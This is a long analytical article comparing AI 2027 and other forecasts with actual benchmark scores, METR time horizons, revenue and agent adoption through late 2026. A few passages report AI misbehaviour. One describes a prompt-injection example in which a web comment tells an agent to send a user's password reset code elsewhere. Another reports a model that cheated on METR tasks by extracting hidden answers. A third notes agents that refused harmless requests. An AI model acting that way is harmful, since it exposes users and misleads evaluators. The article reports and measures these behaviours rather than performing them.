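*Checking in on AI-2027* concluded, mostly from two benchmark scores, that events had "substantially vindicated" the predictions for mid-2025. One commenter calculated that the SWE-bench score had risen by about two points a month instead of the predicted three, and thought the data pointed to "ai-2029 or even later". The post's author replied to another critic that even if progress were 33% slower, the drastic events of January 2027 would slip only to August 2027. That calculation adds a third to the time, but growth at two points a month instead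 of three takes 50% longer, which would move the same events to about November.

Another commenter doubted that the early results were very informative, because the predictions looked only a few months ahead and few people had found them radical. Even a firm sceptic of *AI 2027*, the commenter said, would probably not have expected them to be much further off. The post's author replied that it would help if someone wrote a slower scenario with the same measurements, so that readers could compare the two.

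The owner of the independent tracker works on AI adoption in Hamburg and started the project because colleagues and friends dismissed the scenario. AI agents gather evidence every week, and the owner approves each change to a prediction's status. Each prediction has its own page, which lists the evidence for and against it and what would change the verdict.

The owner argued from the April 2026 results that risks were arriving before the capabilities expected to cause them. SWE-bench scores and the growth of computing power were behind the scenario's predictions, but Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced that month, had found thousands of previously unknown software security flaws without human help. The owner matched this with Agent-2, which appears in the story in January 2027, and counted it as about a year early.

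That match is debatable. In the story, Agent-1 is already a good hacker in late 2025, and Agent-2 differs in that it might be able to escape and survive outside the company. FutureSearch thought Mythos had not reached that level. If Agent-1 is the right comparison, Mythos was a few months late. Finding security flaws is also a capability, so the example shows one capability ahead of others more than it shows risks ahead of capabilities. The tracker has only three predictions ahead and four behind, which does little to settle the matter. The owner later agreed that not all capability predictions were running late.

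In 2025, FutureSearch's forecasters gave 2032 as their median year for a superhuman coder, later than the scenario's writers did, because they expected research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government intervention to slow progress. A year later, one of them wrote that the scenario had seemed far-fetched but that many of its predictions now looked "scarily close" to reality. The examples included the Pentagon's direct contracts with AI companies, a model that became skilled at hacking as a by-product of learning to code, and Anthropic restricting that model to about 40 organisations.

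The reviewer gave no score and admitted having no way to measure how many details were right. A list of striking parallels tends to make a story look more accurate than a check of every claim would. Some of the parallels are also loose. For example, people who sympathise with AI safety lose influence or their jobs in the story's May 2027, and FutureSearch compared this with the US government's attempt in February 2026 to exclude a whole company, Anthropic, from federal work. The reviewer did mention one large absence, China. Even so, the review carries some weight because it came from people who had publicly predicted slower progress.

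The scorecards are less independent than they look. The tracker's owner uses the AI Futures Project's grades as a reference point, and FutureSearch worked on the original forecast. When the scorecards agree, it is partly because they share evidence and judgements.

### Scorecards for "Situational Awareness"

Aschenbrenner's essay has been evaluated at least three times. In June 2025, Nathan Delisle checked its figures for computing power and algorithms and found the predicted growth "roughly supported", although individual models were off the trend by up to a factor of three in either direction. In March 2026, Jamie Harris evaluated the full range of claims and judged the revenue prediction the clearest miss. In mid-2026, the owner of a scorecard website graded eight predictions, with substantial help from Anthropic's Claude in research and drafting. The owner rated three as on track, one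 as wrong, two as still open and two as not yet due.

The three predictions on track were that models would outpace college graduates at knowledge work, that computing power and algorithms would keep improving at the predicted rates, and that investment would rise towards a trillion dollars. Investment had grown even faster than Aschenbrenner expected. The tally would be two misses out of nine if it included revenue, which the grader discussed separately and considered well behind.

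The prediction the grader marked wrong was that open models would fade while American companies kept a lasting lead through secret algorithms. By mid-2026, the Chinese open models DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max were about three to six months behind the best closed models and cost far less to use. Aschenbrenner's essay also argues that AI companies should guard their weights and algorithms as national secrets, but if anyone can download a nearly equivalent model a few months later, secrecy can only delay rivals.

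A reader thought this was a miss but not a clear one, because open models still trailed the leaders and investors were putting huge sums into closed models, presumably expecting the lead to last. The grader accepted that "open models will fade" and "closed models have no lasting advantage" are different claims, and that only the first had clearly failed. The grader would change the verdict back to "open" if open models fell more than about 18 months behind for two generations in a row. *AI 2027*, which predicted that open models would keep up, did better on this point.

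In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) reviewed Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario with him and found that Kokotajlo had foreseen AI agents, American restrictions on chip sales to China and the level of AI revenue in 2023. He had overestimated AI propaganda and how quickly chip factories would be built, and the split of the internet into separate political networks that he predicted has not happened.

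### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Nobody seems to have written the slower scenario that the LessWrong post's author wanted, but other forecasters answered some of the same questions. Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter on AI, ran a survey that asked people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025, and received 421 responses. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, so the group that wrote *AI 2027* helped produce this scorecard too.

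The respondents were not typical of the public, or even of AI researchers. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
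|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

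The starting scores include results from o3, a model OpenAI announced after some respondents had answered. The median forecast was almost exactly right for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too high for SWE-bench and far too low for Cybench. Some respondents had expected companies to avoid publishing high Cybench scores because these would suggest that their models were dangerous. Epoch AI described the OSWorld forecast as fairly close, but a later correction raised the outcome from 66.3% to 72.6%, which made the forecast almost 13 points too low.

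Epoch AI found the revenue result the most striking, because the median forecast was only about half the actual figure. Part of that error came from the survey itself, whose starting value used an OpenAI figure from August 2024. Combined revenue at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Even tripling the correct figure, which was at the high end of what many respondents assumed, would have given only $19.2 billion, whereas actual revenue grew 4.8 times. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, predicted about $17 billion.

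The survey also asked for the probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median answers were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomous behaviour and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. Epoch AI did not calculate a Brier score for these answers, but it comes to 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge skill with much confidence.

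Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than the others, but they were not more accurate. A forecaster's AGI timeline therefore gave little indication of how well they would predict the next year.

### Benjamin Todd's review

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with forecasts by himself and several groups. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimated that what they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months, or 33% to 100% of the pace they predicted.

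Many of these forecasts came from LEAP, a panel in which experts, superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Todd joined it in August 2025 and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most of the panel's, but models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but models reached 53% a year before that. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies reached $100 billion by July.

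Forecasters made their most extreme errors about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 published AI researchers predicted when AI would solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of the seven, on the equations of fluid flow. Todd himself had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

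Todd had a personal interest, because critics had accused him of believing company hype when he argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility. His review supports that article. But he also reported that his own revenue forecast for the end of 2026, $225 billion for the leading companies, may be too high, and that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

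Todd called *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts he had looked at. He relied on its authors' figure of 70–90% for the overall pace rather than measuring it himself.

### Slower than AI 2027, faster than most people expected

Progress can be behind *AI 2027* and ahead of most other forecasts because the scenario predicted much faster progress than they did. On the OSWorld test, for example, *AI 2027* predicted 65% by mid-2025, while the median respondent to the AI Digest survey expected 60% by the end of the year. On 3 October, an agent built on GPT-5 scored 70% on the corrected version of the test. That result came almost three months early for the survey and about a month late for the scenario, if "mid-2025" means August, as *Checking in on AI-2027* assumed.

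The gap was wider for time horizons. Most forecasters in Todd's review expected AI to complete coding tasks of about three hours with 80% success by the end of 2026. The typical run of the *AI 2027* forecasting model gave three working weeks, or about 120 hours, for the same date. The two forecasts differ by a factor of 40, and any result between them would be faster than one and slower than the other. Models reached three hours in April 2026, and in October Todd thought his forecast of six hours by the end of the year was on track. No grader has published these two comparisons in this form.

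Both halves of the description have exceptions. Revenue has exceeded both kinds of forecast. In the scenario, the leading company's annualised revenue is $38 billion in September 2026, and by Todd's figures Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Public concern has fallen short of both. The AI Digest's respondents expected it to reach more than three times its actual level in 2025, and in August 2026 *AI 2027*'s authors said public attention was their largest error.

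## Did AI reach the predicted benchmark scores and task lengths?

By the end of 2025, AI had reached the computer-use score that *AI 2027* predicted for the middle of that year, but not the score it predicted for fixing software. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete was on schedule at that point but has since fallen far behind the forecast, even though it is growing faster than before 2024.

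### Software problems and computer tasks

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives a project's code and a description of the problem, and has to fix the problem by changing the code. It passes if the new code passes a hidden set of tests and nothing that worked before has broken. OSWorld tests ordinary computer use. The model looks at a screen, moves the mouse and types to carry out tasks such as editing a spreadsheet, and a program then checks whether the result is correct.

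| Benchmark | Prediction | Best scores |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% in August 2025, 81% at the end of the year |
| OSWorld | 65% by mid-2025 | 62% at the end of September 2025, 70% on 3 October |
| OSWorld | 80% in early 2026 | 72.6% at the end of 2025 |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 1.3 in early 2026 | 1.13 at the end of 2025 |

If "mid-2025" means August, the OSWorld prediction came true about a month late. The SWE-bench prediction was at least four months late, because the best score in Epoch AI's review of 2025 was still four points short in December. It was also late if results from several parallel attempts count, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reached only 82% that way by the end of September, according to *Checking in on AI-2027*.

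Part of the SWE-bench shortfall depends on the starting point. The scenario started from 72%, which matches a score OpenAI had reported for the then-unreleased o3. The best score when the scenario came out was about 64%, according to tdko, a forum user who compared the forecast with results in August 2025. Measured from 64%, models had covered half of the predicted rise, rather than a fifth, by that August.

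Scores also become less informative as they approach 100%. The problems that models still fail are the hardest ones, or have faulty checks that reject correct answers. Stanford HAI's annual AI Index (2026) found that models were taking only months to master tests meant to challenge them for years.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed the time horizon as a way to express AI's abilities in terms of human ones, because it was unclear what a benchmark percentage meant for real work.

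METR pays skilled professionals to do its tasks as quickly as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. Where it has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate.

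An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the results. The curve gives the agent's chance of success on a task of any length, and it can be written like this:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% time horizon and b is the steepness of the curve. The chance of success is 50% when t equals h, and 80% when t equals h divided by 4^(1/b). If b is 0.8, the 50% horizon is about 5.7 times as long as the 80% horizon. A model can therefore have a long 50% horizon and still be unreliable on much shorter tasks.

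A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish them several times faster. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each one. METR found that GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the project, and someone who already knows the code would often be quicker.

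### The January 2026 revision

In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228, adding 73, removing 15 and updating 53. Some of the old tasks had confusing descriptions or scoring errors, or were easy to cheat on. The number of tasks that take a human at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest.

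| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The ranges in brackets are confidence intervals. The long-run rate hardly changed, partly because METR kept its old estimates for the earliest models. The recent rate rose because the new tasks lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for newer ones. For example, the estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes.

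A horizon that doubles every 165 days grows 4.6-fold in a year, and one that doubles every 89 days grows about 17-fold. The intervals for the old and new tasks overlap, so the effect of the revision is uncertain. But growth since 2024 was faster than the long-run rate on both sets of tasks.

Kokotajlo and colleagues responded by shortening their estimates of the current doubling time, Kokotajlo's from 5.5 months to four and Lifland's to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon AI would need before a company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. He cut it from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

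*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the revision, put recent growth at about tenfold a year. Its author attributed much of this to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it when it succeeds at a task. Companies had been rapidly increasing their spending on it from a low level and could not keep up that pace for long, so the author expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027.

### Why the same data gave two different paces

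The AI Futures Project calculated the pace of 1.04 in February 2026 using a typical run of its forecasting model, chosen from the runs in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as in the story. The pace of 0.66 came from the faulty, steeper curve on the published graph.

About nine months passed between the scenario's publication and the end of 2025. A pace of 1.04 means the typical run takes about 9.4 months to reach the horizon that real models had by then. A pace of 0.66 means the faulty curve reaches it in about six months.

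The error misled at least one reader. In August 2025, tdko pointed out that the published graph showed a horizon of about four hours at the end of the year, whereas GPT-5 had just reached 25 minutes. tdko took this as strong evidence against the forecasting model's assumption that each doubling would take less time than the one before. By December the best public model, GPT-5.2, had reached about 66 minutes on METR's revised tasks. That was far below the published graph but in line with the typical run, so tdko's comparison reflected the graph's error more than a flaw in the assumption.

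The project's forecasters have since built a new model. When they adjusted it by hand to match the scenario's dates, it gave a horizon of about a year by the end of 2026, compared with three working weeks in the old model. They said the new model would have produced a pace between 0.66 and 1.04.

### Three working weeks by the end of 2026

Three working weeks is about 120 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the horizons in METR's data file as of 6 October 2026, with 95% confidence intervals:

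| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
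| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

The predicted 80% horizon is 39 times as long as the longest one in the file, and 18 times as long as the top of that horizon's confidence interval. Unreleased models did not have much longer horizons. METR judged that companies' best internal models had 80% horizons of three to four hours in February and March 2026.

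Those measurements are now more than six months old. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results from a new METR test suite with much longer tasks. Models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information. The same article puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, so the slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* predicted had not yet begun.

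METR's headline horizons are usually for 50% success. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week is too, and 80% horizons are still four to ten times shorter, its 80% horizon is between four and ten hours. Even if a working week is its 80% horizon, that is only a third of the predicted length. No grader seems to have published this comparison, but as of 5 December 2026 the prediction looks very likely to fail.

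The forecast could be on schedule in December 2025 and still miss by so much a year later because its curve keeps getting steeper. In the typical run, the time horizon grows from about one hour to 120 hours during 2026, doubling roughly every eight weeks. Actual time horizons have been doubling every three to four months.

The miss is smaller when measured in time. Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours in April 2026. If the horizon doubles every 89 days from there, it would reach 120 hours in July 2027. If it doubles every 129 days, the latest figure for the period since 2023, it would reach 120 hours in February 2028. Those dates are about seven and 14 months later than predicted, or 76% and 61% of the predicted pace. The 39-fold shortfall is therefore compatible with the authors' overall grades of 65% and 70–90% if the trend continues.

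Horizons have still grown faster than some specialists expected. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and she had concluded that her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). If GPT-6 Astra's working week is a 50% horizon, it is at the top of her January range.

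### How far the measurements can be trusted

METR's older tasks are too short to measure the newest models well. Only five of the 228 take a human 16 hours or more, so a few successes or failures can change the estimate a lot. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives METR's estimate for that model as at least 16 hours.

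This problem affects the 80% horizon less because that horizon falls among shorter tasks, of which METR has many more. Between GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon doubled while the 80% horizon rose by only four minutes. One commenter on *METR Time Horizons* reported that some METR staff thought noise had inflated the recent 50% figures. But Claude Mythos Preview then raised the 80% horizon well above that of earlier models.

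Cheating can make a horizon almost meaningless. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that it exploited faults in the tests more often than any other public model METR had examined with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. Its 50% horizon was 11.3 hours (interval 5–40) if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours (interval 13–11,400). METR considered none of these figures robust. Metavert notes that an earlier METR report found that at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate.

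The estimates of how long the tasks take people are uncertain as well. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for this. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, lengthened the models' horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would lengthen or shorten the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all the models equally doesn't change the growth rate. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would bias the growth rate.

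None of these corrections would rescue the three-week prediction. Multiplying Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon by 2.3 gives about seven hours.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks so that it isn't limited by the maximum score on any one of them. A statistical model uses these scores to estimate how difficult each benchmark is and how capable each AI model is. The index can therefore compare two AI models that were never tested on the same benchmark, and it can continue as researchers replace easy benchmarks with harder ones.

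This makes the index a useful check on METR's results, which come mostly from software tasks that AI companies work especially hard to improve. *METR Time Horizons* found that the index's growth rate also roughly doubled in early 2024, so the acceleration is not peculiar to METR's choice of tasks. By August 2026 the leading score was about 161 and rising by about 15 points a year, according to the estimates used in the scenario's forecasting model.

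*AI 2027* made no predictions about the index, so the index cannot show directly whether the scenario is on schedule. A model that gains 15 points is better at the underlying tests, but the gain doesn't indicate how much more work the model can do. Anthropic calculates a version of the index for its own models, and researchers have used that version to estimate how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research.

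### Easily checked tasks and ordinary work

AI can complete much longer tasks when a computer can easily check the answer. In MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR, an agent has to recreate a complex program in another programming language without seeing the original code. It can compare its version's output with the original's any number of times. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that by June agents could complete MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks. For work of this kind, AI may already be close to the three weeks forecast in the scenario, although completing some of these tasks does not show that AI can complete 80% of them.

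Reinforcement learning helps explain the difference. A company can run a program's tests millions of times and reward the model whenever they pass. Rewarding a good choice of research topic is much harder, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. The same METR report found agents considerably weaker at strategic judgement and at anticipating an opponent.

METR's November tests included more of this open-ended work. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of these tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In the scenario, Agent-2 is nearly as good as the best human experts at designing experiments by January 2027. METR's results suggest that AI is further behind the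 forecast in designing experiments than in coding, although METR tested only one kind of research design.

METR has also cautioned against treating its time horizons as a measure of how many jobs AI can do. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises people who share the graph as a sign that AI will soon replace much of the professional workforce. Most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and results that no program can score. Agents performed substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

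In November, Epoch AI gave six models tasks that its own staff do, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, according to Hong (2026) in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. The six included the two models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

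## Did the unreliable personal agents of 2025 appear, and what came after them?

The unreliable personal assistants that *AI 2027* described did appear. In 2025 OpenAI sold an agent that could shop and book trips, but the agent lost three-quarters of its weekly users within months, and OpenAI has since withdrawn it. Coding agents spread quickly, as the scenario also predicted. By late 2026 tens of millions of people were giving agents work every week, mostly programming and office tasks rather than errands.

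### Assistants for errands

OpenAI released its first errand-running agent, Operator, ten weeks before the scenario came out. Operator viewed web pages through screenshots and clicked, scrolled and typed as a person would. Its successor, ChatGPT agent, followed in July 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) suggested asking it to "plan and buy ingredients to make Japanese breakfast for four". OpenAI trained the agent to ask for permission before buying anything, as the assistants in the scenario do.

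The scenario's other example was adding up a budget spreadsheet. ChatGPT agent could edit spreadsheets, but it scored 45.5% on SpreadsheetBench, a test based on real spreadsheet problems, compared with 71.3% for people.

ChatGPT agent peaked at four million paying weekly users around its launch, according to The Information's *What Went Wrong With OpenAI’s Year of Agents?*. That was about 11% of ChatGPT's paying weekly users, but only 0.6% of all 680 million weekly users. OpenAI had wanted 10% of all weekly users to use it. A few months later, it had fewer than a million. OpenAI halved its forecast of 2025 revenue from agents to $1.4 billion.

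The scenario set no threshold for "widespread usage", but OpenAI's own target is a reasonable one, and the agent fell far short of it.

A person familiar with the ChatGPT Agent project told The Information that people didn't know what to do with a general-purpose agent that used a browser. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users*, some customers also didn't know the agent existed, and it had problems with speed, reliability and security.

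The main security problem was prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions on a web page, hoping that an agent will follow them. For example, OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* describes an agent looking for a restaurant that comes across a malicious comment with instructions to find a password reset code in the user's email and send it to another website.

This risk is one reason OpenAI made the agent ask before buying things. A footnote in *AI 2027* gives a different reason, which is that most people are reluctant at first to allow purchases without oversight. It also predicts that they will get used to automatic small purchases "over the next few years", so that prediction is not due yet.

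The predicted price of hundreds of dollars a month was right for Operator, which OpenAI offered only on its $200-a-month plan. It was less accurate for ChatGPT agent, which customers on cheaper plans could also use, with a limit of 40 messages a month instead of 400.

OpenAI then turned to more specialised tools, such as one that researches products for shoppers. Its help page now directs people who want ChatGPT agent to ChatGPT Work, which produces documents and carries out long tasks across a person's apps and files. Work does not fully replace the agent for errands. One customer complained in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)*, that Work could open LinkedIn but could not continue once the site asked for a login, because it could not hand the browser over to the user.

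Companies are still developing personal assistants. Google, for example, launched Gemini Spark in 2026, which runs all the time and takes instructions through Gmail. But as of 5 December 2026 there is no sign that errand-running assistants have caught on with consumers.

### How often agents fail at everyday tasks

The scenario predicted that social media would be full of stories about agents bungling tasks in hilarious ways. The AI Futures Project called that passage "broadly accurate" and thought coding agents might have been slightly more reliable than it expected. It didn't count the stories, and a count would be weak evidence of how often agents fail. Two benchmarks from 2026 measure failure rates directly.

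In *ClawBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 153 tasks, including making purchases, booking appointments and applying for jobs, on 144 real websites. Their software let the agents fill in every form but blocked the final request, so no agent bought or booked anything. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, completing 33.3% of the tasks, while GPT-5.4 completed 6.5%.

Many of the failures had causes other than faulty reasoning. Websites blocked agents they identified as bots, sometimes because the agents did not type or move the mouse as a person would. Some models refused harmless requests, and others stopped just before the final step.

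The same models did far better on OSWorld, the computer-use benchmark for which the scenario gave figures. OSWorld runs in a controlled environment where no website blocks bots, so scores could rise close to the predicted level while the models still usually failed at errands on real websites.

In November 2026, *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 77 tasks such as choosing a product, planning a trip or researching a question. It set the criteria for success in advance but let the agent choose any answer that met them, such as any bag under $75 that is suitable for a full day's backpacking. A second model checked the agent's claims against the web pages the agent had cited and scored each part of the work from 1 to 5. To pass, an agent needed an overall score of at least 85% and no part below 3.

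Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 did best, each passing 42 of the 77 tasks, or 54.5%. Across all 23 combinations of agent and model, 32.3% of attempts passed. Even the best agents often lost points for making claims that went beyond what their cited pages supported. The model that scored the work agreed with human graders about as often as the graders agreed with each other.

The two benchmarks don't measure how much agents improved between April and November, because EverydayBench tasks mainly require recommendations, plans and documents rather than completed transactions. But both tested models newer than those of mid-2025, and the older models would probably have done worse. The scenario's description of agents as "in practice unreliable" was right for 2025 and still applies to everyday tasks in late 2026.

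### Coding agents

While ChatGPT agent was losing users, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was gaining them. By September 2025, its usage had grown more than tenfold in three months and its annualised revenue had passed $500 million.

OpenAI's rival product, Codex, grew later. It had more than five million weekly users by June 2026, over six times as many as in February, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Work in July, and less than two weeks later the two products together had ten million weekly users, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026). By the end of September they had more than 35 million, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026).

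That is almost nine times as many users as ChatGPT agent had at its peak, but only about 3% of the 1.2 billion people who use ChatGPT each week. All these figures come from OpenAI. The Next Web points out that the figures count anyone active during a week, so they don't show how many people pay or keep coming back.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) describes in more detail who was using Codex in June. Most of the researchers work for OpenAI or are paid by it, and they used automated classifiers to analyse its usage data. They compared people with personal accounts, people whose employers had bought accounts, and OpenAI's own staff. They measured output in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

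| Accounts | Share of users who used Codex in the past 28 days | Codex's share of all output from Codex and ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organisations | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI staff | Almost all | 99.8% |

The few people who used Codex on personal accounts therefore used it very heavily. OpenAI's staff are not typical users, because they have unlimited access and know the models well. The table omits most customers of other companies' agents, so it doesn't show how common coding agents are among programmers.

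The scenario predicted that coding agents would *begin* to transform programming in mid-2025, "out of public focus". Claude Code's early growth supports that. But Codex still had fewer than a million weekly users in February 2026, which suggests that much of the adoption came after mid-2025. These numbers also measure only use, and a tool can become popular without changing how many programmers companies hire.

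The scenario was too early in predicting that people would instruct agents through Slack or Teams. By mid-2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business release notes* described agents that answer follow-up messages in Slack, but the notes do not show how many people use them.

### What was already known in April 2025

A sceptic could argue that the mid-2025 chapter mostly described products that companies had already announced. The scenario itself mentions several of them.

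| Claim for mid-2025 | Existing product that fitted it |
|---|---|
| Companies advertise assistants for errands such as ordering food | Operator, launched in January 2025 with DoorDash as a partner |
| Assistants ask the user to confirm purchases | Operator |
| Agents search the internet at length to answer one question | OpenAI's Deep Research, launched in February 2025 |
| Coding agents work more independently | Devin |
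| The best agents cost hundreds of dollars a month | ChatGPT Pro at $200, Devin at $500 |

OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) warned that the agent would make mistakes and had trouble with calendars and slideshows. In a blog post also titled *Introducing Operator* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison noticed that Operator looked very similar to an October 2024 demonstration by Anthropic. Someone who expected no change after April 2025 would have got every row of the table right.

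The *AI 2027* chapter did add a prediction about which agents would succeed. It correctly predicted that general assistants would improve on Operator but still struggle to find users, while specialised coding agents did well. OpenAI had expected otherwise, despite having the most information about its own product. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in early 2025 that agents might join the workforce that year and "materially change the output of companies", and the company's targets for ChatGPT agent were similarly ambitious.

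Even this prediction was not very bold. Many people who doubted the scenario's later chapters would also have expected the assistants to disappoint. The prediction's success is better evidence of understanding the products of early 2025 than of being able to predict 2027.

### The scatterbrained employee

The scenario compares Agent-1 to "a scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management" because it is quick at coding but bad at long tasks. By early 2026 in the scenario, the public can use Agent-1, and people divide a day's work into smaller pieces for it and automate the routine parts of their jobs.

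Johnston and colleagues found that many people do manage Codex this way. More than 10% of its users run at least three agents at once at some point each week, and 26.6% use saved instructions for complicated procedures. The most intensive users at OpenAI spend their time delegating tasks to agents, monitoring them and reviewing their output.

However, people now give agents much larger tasks than in the scenario. Between January and June 2026, the share of people with personal Codex accounts who had requested a task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose almost tenfold. An automated classifier estimated those times, and the figure includes requests whether or not Codex completed them. But models could complete some week-long coding tasks by November, so their programming ability had exceeded the description of Agent-1.

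For other office work, the comparison to a scatterbrained employee still fits. The best models on EverydayBench fail almost half of its tasks, often through small lapses such as an unsupported claim. Their strengths also vary by task. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most reliable at looking things up and Claude Fable 5.1 at planning, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 tied for first at producing customised documents and tools. No grader seems to have checked the employee comparison separately.

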